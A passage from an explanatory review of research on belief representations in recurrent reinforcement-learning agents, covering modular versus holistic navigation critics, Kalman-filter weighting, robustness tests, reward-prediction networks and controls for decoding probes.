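Most of these agents had trained for 10,000 trials after the initial phase. When holistic agents trained for 100,000 trials instead, their weighting improved and came to match the training noise. The holistic architecture can therefore learn a suitable weighting, but it needs much more training to do so.

A larger difference in noise between the two sources also helped. With prediction noise of 0.4 and observation noise of 0.1, the ideal gain is 0.16 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.94, and a bad weighting hurts performance more. Agents with holistic critics then learned to rely on observations even without the extra training.

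The longer runs show that an undivided network can reach a weighting similar to the Kalman-like update that only networks with a separate belief module had learned after 10,000 trials. The division is therefore better described as a bias that speeds up learning than as a requirement for learning the update. Zhang and colleagues also present it as mainly a gain in data efficiency, although they found that holistic agents still performed worse in unfamiliar conditions after the extra training.

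The noise test measures only the actor's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the modular critic's own recurrent module uses the right weighting too.

### What a matching pattern can establish

If an agent fails under the same conditions as a filter, it probably weights its evidence in a similar way. This is part of the middle grade of readability, which requires a known update rule. But a Kalman filter also tracks how uncertain its estimate is, and the noise test doesn't show that the agents do this.

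Because the gain is constant in the standard task, the EKF would produce exactly the same position estimates if its covariance matrix were deleted and its gain fixed at 0.8. An LSTM could likewise have the weighting built into its connections and update its estimate correctly without any activity that represents uncertainty. Nothing in its activity would need to reflect that the estimate is less reliable after 2 seconds of driving than after half a second.

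The reference agents in the test were filters with fixed gains. An LSTM that gave observations less weight once they became less reliable would have been closer to Bayesian estimation under the new conditions, but a worse match to the reference agent. The modular agent's close match therefore suggests that it mostly kept its old weighting, much like the tiger agent that keeps waiting for a lead of two sounds after the sounds have become less reliable.

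The agents had little reason to do otherwise in training, because the noise levels stayed the same from trial to trial once the researchers had switched on the observation noise. The gain would have to change in a task where reliability varied from trial to trial, or where the old speed carried over into the new one. To do well on such a task, an agent would have to track something like uncertainty, which researchers could then look for in the recurrent module. The decoders that Zhang and colleagues describe in the main text recover variables such as the agent's position, but not the uncertainty in that position.

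Work on other tasks gives another reason not to infer a Bayesian belief from good behaviour. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent agents trained on families of related tasks, including versions of the tiger problem. They used a stricter comparison, state machine simulation, which Mikulik and colleagues had applied to bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

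The method trains one network to translate the agent's internal states into Bayesian beliefs, and another to translate the beliefs back into internal states. It then measures how far each translated state is from the correct one, and how much reward is lost when the translated state replaces the original. The two systems count as equivalent only if the translation error and the loss of reward are small in both directions.

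This test is harder to pass than decoding because it also requires recovering the agent's internal state from the belief. For example, a tiger agent might remember the order of the sounds, with one internal state for left then right and another for right then left, although the Bayesian belief is 0.50 in both cases. A decoder could recover the belief from either state, but no decoder could recover the state from the belief, because two states correspond to it.

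Kuo and colleagues found that agents trained only on reward had internal states that were less equivalent to Bayesian beliefs than those of agents that also learned to predict their observations and rewards. This was true even on tasks where both kinds of agent reached the best policy. Applying the same method to the navigation task would mean translating between the LSTM's activity and the EKF's estimate and covariance. This would show whether the LSTM also tracks uncertainty, and whether it stores anything the filter does not.

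A more modest experiment could measure the gain directly by adding 50 cm/s to a single observation of speed and recording how far the decoded position shifts on the next step. With a gain of 0.8, the estimated speed should rise by 40 cm/s, which moves the estimated position by 4 cm in a tenth of a second. The shift would be 1 cm with a gain of 0.2 and 5 cm with a gain of 1.0. Averaged over many trials, these shifts could show whether an agent combines its sources or picks the better one.

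Even that would change only the agent's input. To reach the highest grade of readability, the experimenter would have to edit the memory itself, for instance by changing the actor's LSTM activity so that the decoded position moved 50 cm closer to the target. If the agent uses that activity as its estimate of position, it should stop about 50 cm short. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues vary the noise and task conditions and record the resulting activity, but they report no experiment in which they edit it.

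## Unseen conditions, and which division made the difference

An agent that weights its evidence well in training may still fail when conditions change. After training, Zhang and colleagues tested this by making the joystick move the agent faster than before and, in a separate test, by displacing the agent with a push in the middle of a trial. They froze the networks' weights in both tests, so an agent could adapt only through changes in its memory's activity. In both tests, the agent's commands are a misleading guide to its movement, but its observed speed stays correct on average, so an agent that relies on observation should cope better.

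### A faster joystick

For the first test, the researchers multiplied the joystick's maximum speed of 200 cm/s, the turning speed and the noise by 1.5 or 2. An agent that repeated its old actions at double speed would travel twice as far as it should.

Suppose a Kalman filter still predicts 200 cm/s from a full push of the joystick, but observes the true speed of 400 cm/s. With a gain of 0.8, it estimates 200 + 0.8 × 200 = 360 cm/s. With a gain of 0.2, it estimates 240 cm/s. After one second the agent has travelled 400 cm, so its estimated position is 40 cm short with the higher gain and 160 cm short with the lower one. The reward zone has a radius of 65 cm, so only the 40 cm error is small enough for the agent to stop successfully.

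Both agents would overshoot because they would keep driving until their estimate reached the target. The table shows the overshoot for an agent driving at full speed, without noise, towards a target 400 cm straight ahead.

| Joystick speed | Overshoot with gain 0.8 | Overshoot with gain 0.2 | Overshoot if the agent repeats its old actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 29 cm | 145 cm | 200 cm |
| 2× | 44 cm | 267 cm | 400 cm |
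| 3× | 62 cm | 457 cm | 800 cm |
| 4× | 71 cm | 600 cm | 1,200 cm |

The trained agents followed the same general pattern. Zhang and colleagues gave each type of agent 8,000 trials at each speed, using the same 1,000 targets for each of the eight seeds. Agents with modular critics stopped closer to the target than agents with holistic critics. The fully modular agent had the smallest errors, which were comparable to those of the two monkeys. The monkeys could learn during the test, but they performed steadily from the first trial, so they probably didn't need to.

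Part of the modular agent's advantage may come from where it aims. All the agents, like the monkeys, tended to stop short of the target's centre, because stopping early inside the zone earns the same reward sooner. In training, stopping 40 cm early saves two steps at full speed and raises the value of the reward by about 6%. The modular agent had learned to stop nearer the edge of the zone than the holistic agent, which left it more room to overshoot. In the example at double speed, an agent that aimed 40 cm short and had a filter with a gain of 0.8 would stop exactly on the target. With the same aim and a gain of 0.2, it would still overshoot by 200 cm, so the weighting matters more than the aim.

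### Reading position from the actor's memory

The researchers recorded the activity of the actor's recurrent module to find out whether the agents had lost track of their position. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to fit a linear decoder that predicts the agent's true x and y coordinates from this activity. For each seed and joystick speed, they fitted the decoder on 1,400 trials and tested it on another 600. The decoding error is the average distance between the decoded and true positions.

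All the agents had small decoding errors at the training speed. At higher speeds, the agents that stopped less accurately also had larger decoding errors. The same relationship held from trial to trial, so an agent's memory tended to contain less accurate information about position on trials where the agent stopped further from the target.

These errors don't directly measure the mistake in the estimate the actor uses, because the researchers fitted a new decoder at each speed. On a straight path at double speed, a filter with a gain of 0.2 always estimates 60% of the true distance. A decoder fitted at that speed could divide the estimate by 0.6 and recover the position almost perfectly, even while the agent overshot by 267 cm. The increase in decoding error therefore shows that some position information was missing from the memory or harder to read, and it may understate how wrong the agent's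 own estimate was. A decoder fitted at the training speed and applied unchanged at double speed would better measure the agent's mistake, as long as the faster movement didn't change how the memory encoded position.

The correlation between decoding and stopping errors could also arise because poor steering increases the decoding error. An agent that overshoots travels further, and errors in tracking position grow with distance. Separating the two explanations requires an agent whose belief is known to be good, such as the one with an extended Kalman filter in its actor.

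### Pushes during the journey

In the second test, each push lasted one second and peaked between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds into the trial. It added up to 200 cm/s to the agent's speed, forwards or backwards, and up to 120° per second to its turning speed in either direction. Its strength followed a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds.

The largest forward push would carry an agent about 100 cm on a straight path. The push affects the observed speed but not the command, so a filter with a gain of 0.8 would register 80 cm of this movement and miss 20 cm. A filter with a gain of 0.2 would miss 80 cm, which is more than the radius of the reward zone. The largest turning push would rotate the agent by about 60°, of which the first filter would miss 12° and the second 48°.

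Agents with modular critics again made errors comparable to the monkeys', and much smaller than those of agents with holistic critics. They also compensated more for the pushes. The researchers decoded each agent's position at the end of the trial and compared the error in the decoded position with the total size of the push. If an agent's memory registers only part of a forward push, the decoded position should fall behind the true one, so this error should correlate negatively with the size of the push.

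The correlations for the four types of agent were −0.67, −0.69, −0.42 and −0.30 for distance, and −0.30, −0.31, −0.26 and −0.19 for direction. Zhang and colleagues found that pushes disturbed the decoded positions less in agents with modular critics, so the two weaker correlations in each list are presumably from those agents. None is zero, as one would expect if every agent still gave some weight to its commands.

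The push test is more informative about the agents' memories than the speed test is. Pushes differed in size and direction from trial to trial, so a decoder could not correct for a missed push by multiplying every position by the same number.

### Why the modular agents' training suited these tests

Agents do better on the two tests if they rely on observation, which the modular agents had learned to do from the noise in their training. To check how much the results depended on that noise, Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on the agents they had trained with 16 combinations of prediction and observation noise. Modular agents did best if their observations had been more reliable than their predictions in training, less well if the two had been equally reliable, and worst if observations had been less reliable. Across these agents, the more an agent relied on observation, the better it coped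 with the new conditions.

Dividing the network therefore helped the agent learn which source was more reliable, but did not by itself make the agent robust. This knowledge carried over because the same source remained reliable in the tests. In their 2022 abstract, Zhang and colleagues linked the benefit of accurate observation to tasks with "novel observable dynamics", meaning that the agent's movement changes in a way it can observe.

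The weighting that a Kalman filter learns from the training noise is not the best one for the speed test. After one second at double speed, a filter with a gain of 0.8 is 40 cm short on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 cm. An agent that ignored its commands would have no average error and a standard deviation of about 13 cm. Success in this test is therefore good evidence that an agent relies on observation, but not that it combines observations with its commands as a Kalman filter would.

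### Comparing the critics pair by pair

The researchers ran harder versions of both tests on their grid of five critics and three actors to find out which part of the division mattered. The joystick was three to four times as fast as in training, and pushes could add as much as 800 cm/s of forward speed and 180° per second of turning.

| Change of critic | What the change does | Result under the new conditions |
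|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | confines value, with belief already confined | better |
| 2 to 4 | confines value, with belief not confined | better |
| 4 to 5 | confines belief, with value already confined | better |
| 2 to 3 | confines belief, with value not confined | no benefit |
| 1 to 3 | replaces one recurrent module with a recurrent and a memoryless one | no benefit |

Confining value helped in both comparisons, but confining belief helped only if the critic also confined value. Critic 5 did best, and the best agent combined it with the modular actor.

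The number of modules cannot explain these results, because critic 3 has the same kinds of modules as critic 5, in the same order, but performed no better than the single-module critic 1. Extra depth is also an unlikely explanation, because critic 3 has the same two additional layers as critic 5.

The benefit of confining belief is less certain than the benefit of confining value, because the simpler units that replace critic 4's second LSTM may be easier to train regardless of where the belief forms.

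Zhang and colleagues conclude that the modules' specialisation matters, rather than their number. The grid shows that the wiring matters, but wiring can improve learning without giving each module a separate job. For example, a critic has to value actions the agent never took, because training compares the recorded action with the one the actor would choose now. If the recurrent module receives these hypothetical actions, they may leave traces in its memory of the trial, depending on how the training code handles that memory. Critic 5 avoids this problem because the current action bypasses its recurrent module, so it might learn better even if that module still did much of the value computation.

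### How the critic affects the actor's belief

The critic's design affected how accurately the actor's memory tracked position, through the signal that trains the actor. For each weight w in the actor, training makes a change proportional to

(∂Q/∂a) × (∂a/∂w)

The first factor is the change in the critic's value estimate for a small movement of the joystick. The second is the effect of the weight on the actor's action, including through the actor's memory of earlier steps. The agent's true position is not in this expression, so the actor's recurrent module learns to track position only because better tracking leads to actions to which the critic assigns higher values.

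A critic that relies on commands would therefore overvalue driving on whenever noise had carried the agent further than its command implied, and training would push the actor away from the correct weighting. Real rewards should eventually correct the critic, but until then the actor trains on its inaccurate estimates.

The grid results fit this account. A recurrent module confined to belief helped the actor when the critic was modular, and the resulting agent tracked its position more accurately under the new conditions. In the training task, agents whose critics had larger temporal-difference errors earned rewards at a lower rate, with a correlation of −0.93. The critic may not have caused the difference in reward rate, because an actor that stops reliably also makes its rewards easier to predict.

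The agent with a holistic critic and an extended Kalman filter in its actor provides better evidence. After 100,000 trials, it did better on the harder tests than the fully holistic agent, which suggests that the fully holistic agent's learned belief was part of its problem. But the agent with the filter still did worse than the modular agent, even though the filter gave it a good belief, so the holistic critic had also trained it to steer less well.

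The modular agent even outperformed the agent that used the filter in both its actor and its critics. It may have steered better. It may also have given observations more weight than the filter did with its gain of 0.8, which would have helped in these tests. The earlier noise test could not rule out this second explanation.

### The gap after longer training

Ten times more training improved the holistic agents' weighting and their results in both tests. They still did worse than modular agents trained for just as long, and the gap was clearer in the harder tests.

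Steering probably accounts for much of what remained. At four times the normal speed, pushing the joystick fully forward moves the agent 80 cm in a single step, more than the radius of the reward zone. Even an agent with an exact estimate of its position can miss the target if it doesn't ease off the joystick in time. The harder tests therefore measure control as well as belief, so the size of the gap in them doesn't measure how much better the modular agent's belief is.

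### Tasks that favour the holistic agent

The holistic agent's success with very unreliable observations should carry over to a task in which the joystick works normally but the observed speed is wrong. Suppose an agent moved at 200 cm/s, as commanded, but observed 400 cm/s. After one second, a filter with a gain of 0.8 would overestimate the distance by 160 cm and one with a gain of 0.2 by 40 cm, the reverse of their errors in the speed test.

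The holistic agent's way of steering could also be an advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest a task where the reward shrinks with distance from the target's centre but not with time. The holistic agent should win this task because it tends to stop nearer the centre, while the modular agent saves time by stopping near the edge. In his tutorial, Zhang suggests another task that would reward curved paths. Both tasks are thought experiments, but the researchers did run the test with unreliable observations.

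They connect these examples to the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no built-in preference for certain solutions can be best for every possible task. *Modularity is the Bedrock of* (2026) goes further, arguing from the same theorems that designers should build modules for specific problems instead of undivided general-purpose systems. The theorems imply that a design has to suit its task, but an undivided network can do that too, so they support only part of this argument. Whether a particular division helps has to be tested in experiments such as the grid, where confining belief alone brought no benefit.

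### Choosing saved weights by their test scores

The researchers tested each agent's best saved version, which probably makes all the agents look more robust than they would be in practice. For the speed test, they chose the version with the highest average reward rate across normal speed, 1.5× and 2×. For agents that had trained longer, they averaged across 1×, 2×, 3× and 4× instead. For the push test, they used a similar average over trials with and without pushes. The researchers used these trials to choose among saved weights, though not to train them.

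Saving one version every 500 trials gave about 20 to choose from after 10,000 trials and about 200 after 100,000. Suppose the success rates of these versions under the new conditions varied independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 20 would typically be about 9 points above the average, and the best of 200 about 14 points above it. Neighbouring versions resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller. Still, someone training an agent for unknown conditions could not choose its weights by how well they did under those conditions.

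The comparison between architectures is more reliable than the absolute scores because the researchers used the same rule, choosing the best saved version, for every architecture. This rule raises the score most for the architecture that varies most between saved versions. If that was the holistic architecture, the rule would have narrowed the gap between it and the others.

Other evidence does not depend on which saved versions were chosen. Zhang and colleagues plotted the average reward rate with the faster joystick throughout training, and the modular agent learned to cope faster and better than the others. They released the weights only of the versions used in the analyses, but their public data include the performance scores of every saved version, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with the final version of each agent, or with versions chosen only by their scores at normal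 speed.

### Replications and related work

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the speed and push tests. Zhang's tutorial lets students repeat part of the speed test, including the decoding, but it uses agents he had already trained. Students can therefore confirm that the analysis works, but not that newly trained agents would behave the same way.

Two papers from 2025 extend the approach to other agents. In one of them, *A Multi-Region Brain Model to Elucidate the Role of Hippocampus*, Xie, Hwang and colleagues varied how two memory areas connect in a model of the brain. One area contained grid cells and the other place cells, both of which represent location. A recurrent network chose the actions. They compared how well the resulting agents learned a two-choice spatial task and what their networks represented. Like the grid of critics, the study varies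 the connections between modules, but it uses a different task and does not test the same division between belief and value.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, encouraged networks to use few, mainly local connections. Functional modules emerged during training, though the researchers had not assigned jobs to modules in advance. They then changed the weights directly to check what the modules did. Intervening in the same way on the navigation agents could show whether critic 5's modules do separate jobs or only have separate inputs.

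## Networks trained only to predict reward

A navigation agent can miss its target because it steers badly or because it has lost track of its position, and the two are hard to tell apart. Hennig and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network only to predict reward, in tasks without actions. The tasks are simple enough that they could calculate the exact belief at every step, and they tested whether the trained network's memory had come to resemble that belief.

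### Waiting for a reward that may not come

The main tasks come from an experiment on mice that Starkweather and colleagues published in 2017. A mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The drop always arrives in Task 1, but in Task 2 it is omitted without any signal on 10% of trials, so after an odour the mouse cannot be sure whether a reward is coming.

The model of these tasks has time steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step the network observes an odour, a reward or nothing. The reward comes 6 to 14 steps after the odour, most often after 10. At least 10 more steps then pass, after which the next odour has a 1 in 8 chance of arriving at each step. The state has to include how long the current wait has lasted, so there are 25 states, 14 for waiting for a reward and 11 for waiting for an odour.

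The table applies Bayes' rule to these settings for a trial on which no reward has come yet.

| Steps since the odour | Task 1: chance of reward at the next step | Task 2: belief that a reward is still coming | Task 2: chance of reward at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A reward at the last possible moment is therefore certain in Task 1 but surprising in Task 2. The mice's dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles the temporal-difference error, showed the same contrast, responding less to later rewards in Task 1 and more to later rewards in Task 2.

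### A belief model and a network without one

Hennig and colleagues compared two ways of predicting reward. Their belief model applies Bayes' rule with the task's true probabilities, then computes value as a weighted sum of the 25 beliefs:

Vₜ = Σₖ w(k) bₜ(k)

Because there are no actions to evaluate here, V is the expected return from the present situation, which is the average of the states' values weighted by their probabilities. A weighted sum can therefore give V exactly. The model learns only the weights w.

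The alternative is a recurrent network, which learns its own summary z of the past and computes value from that:

Vₜ = w · zₜ + w₀

Its recurrent module is a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 50 units in the main experiments. Training adjusts both the GRU and w to reduce the temporal-difference error, with a discount factor of 0.93. The network never receives the task's probabilities or a belief to copy. Each training sequence joins 20 trials together, so the network must also estimate value during the gaps between trials. The researchers trained 12 networks on each task, with different random initial weights, for up to 150 passes through a session of 10,000 trials.

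After training, the networks' errors at the time of reward were nearly identical to the belief model's and reproduced both dopamine patterns. This similarity can't show whether the networks contain beliefs, so the researchers examined their activity.

### Three tests for a belief

The first test is the linear regression described earlier, which maps the network's 50 activities onto the 25 beliefs. The researchers fitted it on one session of 1,000 trials and scored it on another. In Task 1, the trained networks' activity explained 0.61 of the variance in the beliefs, compared with 0.38 before training. In Task 2, it explained 0.67, compared with 0.41 before training.

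Training therefore made the beliefs easier to read, although the decoder still could not recover about a third of their variance. The preprint by Hennig and colleagues gave higher scores, 0.69 and 0.76 after training against 0.47 and 0.50 before. The gain from training is almost the same in both versions, so it is more reliable than the scores themselves. Predicting value does not require this gain, because value is a single number at each step and the belief is 25 numbers.

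In the second test, a decoder estimates the true state from the network's activity. It assigns a probability to each of the 25 states, and its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. This score penalises both too much and too little confidence. Just after an odour in Task 2, a decoder that gives 0.90 to "a reward is coming" scores −0.33 on average, while an overconfident one that gives 0.99 scores −0.47. No decoder that relies on past observations can beat the exact belief on average, so the exact belief's score is the highest achievable. Decoders for the trained networks came close to it and easily beat those for the same networks before training.

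The second decoder can also read some beliefs that the first would miss, because it converts its weighted sums into probabilities with an exponential function. In the tiger agent, for example, each sound from the left adds 1.73 to the log-odds that the tiger is there, so the log-odds are a straight-line function of the agent's count, while the probability follows a curve. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) showed that a purely linear memory can reproduce such log-odds exactly if the hidden state changes deterministically. The odour tasks do not meet that condition, but the result is a reason to test for more than one format.

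The third test examined how activity changes over time. The researchers first looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same while no odour or reward arrives. The exact belief in Task 2 has one because, after the minimum wait for an odour, the odour is equally likely at every step and further silence gives no information. Of the 24 trained networks, 22 had a single fixed point. The other two, both trained on Task 1, had a second one for the wait for a reward. This second point is also consistent with the task, because Task 1 never omits a reward and the belief after step 14 is undefined.

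They then measured how long an event affects the network. With the network at its fixed point, they presented one odour and counted the steps until activity returned to that point. They called this count the odour memory, and measured the reward memory in the same way. In Task 2, the exact belief takes about 15 steps to return after an odour and about 10 after a reward. In both tasks, every trained network's odour memory was longer than its reward memory. Every network trained on Task 1 also had a longer odour memory than any network trained on Task 2, as one would expect if only Task 2 trains a network to stop predicting a reward that has not arrived.

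The networks match the exact belief less closely than these comparisons suggest. In the preprint, odour memory lasted an average of 49 steps in Task 2 networks, about three times as long as in the exact belief, and 310 steps in Task 1 networks. Some of the excess may come from the strict threshold for a full return.

A third task, based on a 2018 experiment by Babayan and colleagues, shows a similar limit. Rewards are small or large in blocks of five trials, so the network has to remember which block it is in. An example network kept separate resting patterns for the two blocks for 65 steps, the longest wait in its training data. After a longer wait, both patterns drifted to the same fixed point, whereas an exact belief would have kept them apart indefinitely.

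### Two units are enough to predict value

Hennig and colleagues repeated the analysis for Task 2 on networks of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 units. Even the two-unit networks matched the belief model's prediction errors, but they were much less belief-like in both the regression and the state decoding. Scores on these two tests rose with network size. Good value predictions are therefore not evidence that a module contains a readable belief.

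Part of this size effect comes from using linear regression. In Task 2 the belief depends only on whether the last event was an odour or a reward and on how many steps ago it happened. The belief takes 14 forms after an odour and 10 after a reward before settling into the same resting belief, for a total of 25. None of these 25 beliefs is a weighted sum of the others. A linear decoder that reads two units can only produce beliefs that lie on a plane, so it can't fit them all.

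Two units could still contain everything needed to work out the belief if one encoded the type of the last event and the other encoded the time since it. The low scores therefore show only that a linear decoder can't read the full belief from two units. Hennig and colleagues chose linear decoders to be conservative in claiming a resemblance to beliefs, but this choice also makes a low score weak evidence that the information is missing.

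Size had no such effect on the dynamical test. Trained networks of every size, even those with only two units, had longer odour memories than reward memories. A network can evidently learn the task's timing without making the full belief readable, so the dynamical test can't replace the other two tests.

### Untrained networks that pass the decoding tests

The comparison with the untrained networks may understate how well a decoder can do on a network that hasn't been trained. Those networks used PyTorch's default initial weights, and larger ones scored better on the decoding tests. Hennig and colleagues also built untrained networks with better-chosen random weights by varying one setting, the gain, which scales the recurrent weights and so controls how long the response to an event lasts. They froze the recurrent module in these networks and trained only the weighted sum that reads out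 value.

The recurrent module in these networks had learned nothing about the task. With a suitable gain, the networks still predicted value nearly as well as the trained ones and reproduced the dopamine patterns. Decoders could also recover beliefs and true states from their activity.

The number of beliefs may explain how this is possible. Suppose a 50-unit network produces a pattern of activity at each of the 25 relevant moments, and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. A linear decoder can then match the 25 patterns to the 25 beliefs, or to any other 25 targets. The network only needs to respond differently to each moment, and random connections can do that if the response lasts long enough. In practice the fit is imperfect, partly because earlier trials leave traces in the activity. The two-way translation that Kuo and colleagues used would expose such traces, since they cannot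 be reconstructed from the belief.

The dynamical test did separate trained from untrained networks. With a gain of 1.9, which gave the best results, untrained networks took about 200 steps to return to their fixed point after either an odour or a reward, with no difference on average. Every trained network took longer to return after an odour than after a reward. This test is harder for a random network to pass because the test has no fitted weights. A larger or longer-lasting memory gives a decoder more information to use, but it doesn't make the memory of odours outlast that of rewards.

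Passing this test does not prove that the network has a belief, because the summary measure only requires one memory to be longer than the other. A simple timer with two settings would also pass.

Decoders also do well on untrained networks in other fields. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network that generates molecules. Linear decoders for a molecule's drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. The decoders were reading properties that the architecture and input format already made available.

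### Controls for decoders

Testing a decoder on an untrained network shows what it can extract before the network has learned anything, while a control task measures what the decoder can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for language networks. Hewitt and Liang trained decoders, also called probes, to identify each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language network from 2018. For the control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and trained the same kind of decoder to predict those labels. The decoder could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between part-of-speech accuracy and control accuracy the decoder's selectivity.

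| Decoder | Activity it reads | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | untrained recurrent layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so most of its extra capacity went into memorising. A nonlinear decoder used to look for a hidden belief in a two-unit network could also memorise. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the same problem in newer language models, where a control task exposed six false positives from a nonlinear decoder.

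In the last two rows of the table, the decoder for ELMo's second layer was barely more accurate than the decoder for an untrained layer. Its selectivity was 10.8 points higher, which suggests that it relied less on recognising individual words.

In the odour tasks, moments such as "seven steps after an odour" correspond to words. A control task would replace the belief at each of the 25 moments with a random target. By the argument above, a linear decoder would probably fit these targets almost as well as it fits the beliefs, in both trained and untrained networks. If so, the belief decoder's fit would show only that the network can tell the moments apart.

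*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind on language models. One gives every position in a chain of reasoning a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among cases at the same position, so the decoder can't succeed by recognising the position. The second control wouldn't work in Task 2, because all cases at the same moment have the same belief, so shuffling changes nothing. It would work in the task with small and large rewards, where the same moment can fall in either block. A decoder that beat this control would be reading information about the block as well as the time.

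*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels make the task unnaturally simple. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but its control label never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a decoding method that seemed unselective because it reached 74% on the control task, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that a network may itself encode what the control task requires. A trained reward predictor could likewise do well on random targets because it keeps track of time, which its task requires. Low selectivity is therefore inconclusive, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes.

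Some controls test a specific rival explanation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave language models long sequences of letters from processes with hidden states and decoded beliefs about those states from the models' activity. Decoders for shuffled or random beliefs scored very low. That rules out pure chance, but an untrained reward predictor would probably pass the same check. The paper also tested whether the activity predicted the beliefs better than the correct next-letter probabilities did. It did for two of the four families of processes, so the activity contained more than a forecast of the next letter. For a third family, the beliefs and the forecast are linearly equivalent, so no linear decoder could separate them. Task 2 has the same problem with belief and elapsed time, and separating them requires a different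 task rather than a better decoder.

### Decoding a belief that the network does not use

Even a decoder that passes every control may read activity that has no effect on the network's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, traced one cause to ordinary linear regression. If the directions of activity are uncorrelated, the weight that a decoder gives to each one is

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance of the direction + penalty)

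Ordinary regression does not penalise large weights, so a faint direction can dominate the decoder. Suppose a strong direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while a faint one has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.01 changes these to about 0.50 and 0.10.

Emneby and colleagues compared an ordinary decoder with a ridge decoder on a small network that predicts the output of a three-state process. The ordinary decoder's error in reading the belief was about 40 times smaller. But editing the network's activity along the directions it found barely changed the network's predictions, while editing along the ridge decoder's directions changed them almost exactly as the new belief required. They had chosen the ridge penalty that made the edits work best, which researchers can't do if they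 only decode.

Hennig and colleagues used ordinary regression, but first added random noise to each unit, equal to 5% of its normal variation. The noise works much like a ridge penalty, because large weights on directions along which activity varies little would amplify it. Their conclusions held at other noise levels. But they didn't change the networks' activity, so their tests can't show whether the networks used the directions the decoder found to compute value.

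*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A variable is weakly decodable if a decoder for it works on new data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the decoder still works, without refitting, after the experimenter changes the inputs the variable depends on. Hennig and colleagues' regression shows weak decodability, because it was fitted and scored on sessions with the same task settings.

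### Where memory ends and value begins

Hennig and colleagues' network keeps all its memory in the GRU and computes value as a memoryless weighted sum of the GRU's activity. Evidence can therefore accumulate in only one part of the network, as in the modular navigation critic. But the holistic critic also computed value as a weighted sum of its recurrent activity. Whether such a network counts as modular depends partly on how much computation must follow the memory to count as a separate module.

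In the odour tasks, the belief model computes value as a weighted sum of beliefs, so the GRU could in principle hold only the belief and let its readout, also a weighted sum, compute the value. This is harder when the agent has to choose between actions. In the tiger problem with one step left, the best expected reward is −1 while the belief that the tiger is on the left is between 0.1 and 0.9, and it rises linearly as the belief moves from that range towards 0 or 1. A weighted sum of the beliefs can't produce these bends, so a network with only a weighted sum after its memory has to form them inside the memory. Two memoryless layers after the memory could form them instead.

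More computation after the memory makes separation possible but doesn't ensure it. Extra layers alone did not help the navigation critics, but withholding the current action did. The odour tasks have no actions, so they can't be used to test this effect.

*Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues, 2025) separates memory from readout more strictly, in a model of the brain. The memory is a recurrent module that represents part of the cortex, and the readout represents the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. In ordinary training, each change to the memory depends on the readout's weights, but there is no obvious way for that information to reach the cortex. Tsurumi and colleagues therefore replaced those weights with fixed random numbers in the rule that trains the memory. The readout's weights gradually aligned with the random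 numbers, so the memory still received useful corrections.

Tsurumi and colleagues compared networks of 5 to 40 units on a task with a fixed delay between cue and reward. At every size, networks trained in this way estimated value more accurately than networks with an untrained memory. Hennig and colleagues' best untrained networks, which had carefully chosen gains, came closer to the trained ones. Tsurumi and colleagues point out that an untrained network's response to the same cue differs from trial to trial, which makes it harder for the readout to identify the cue as the same event each time.

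Experiments on mice suggest that the brain may represent different parts of the belief separately. When researchers inactivated the prefrontal cortex, the dopamine responses in Task 2 came to resemble those in Task 1, as if the mice no longer allowed for the possibility that the reward might not come. The inactivation did not affect their estimates of when the reward would come. Hennig and colleagues suggest that different circuits may track different kinds of uncertainty, and acknowledge that their network could not reveal such a division because it has a single recurrent layer.

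## Beliefs inside undivided agents

Hennig and colleagues trained networks that developed belief-like activity in a single recurrent layer, but those networks did not choose actions. Lambrechts and colleagues looked for beliefs in undivided agents that do choose actions. They measured how much information an agent's memory contained about the correct belief, and how that amount changed during training.

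### A maze and a mountain

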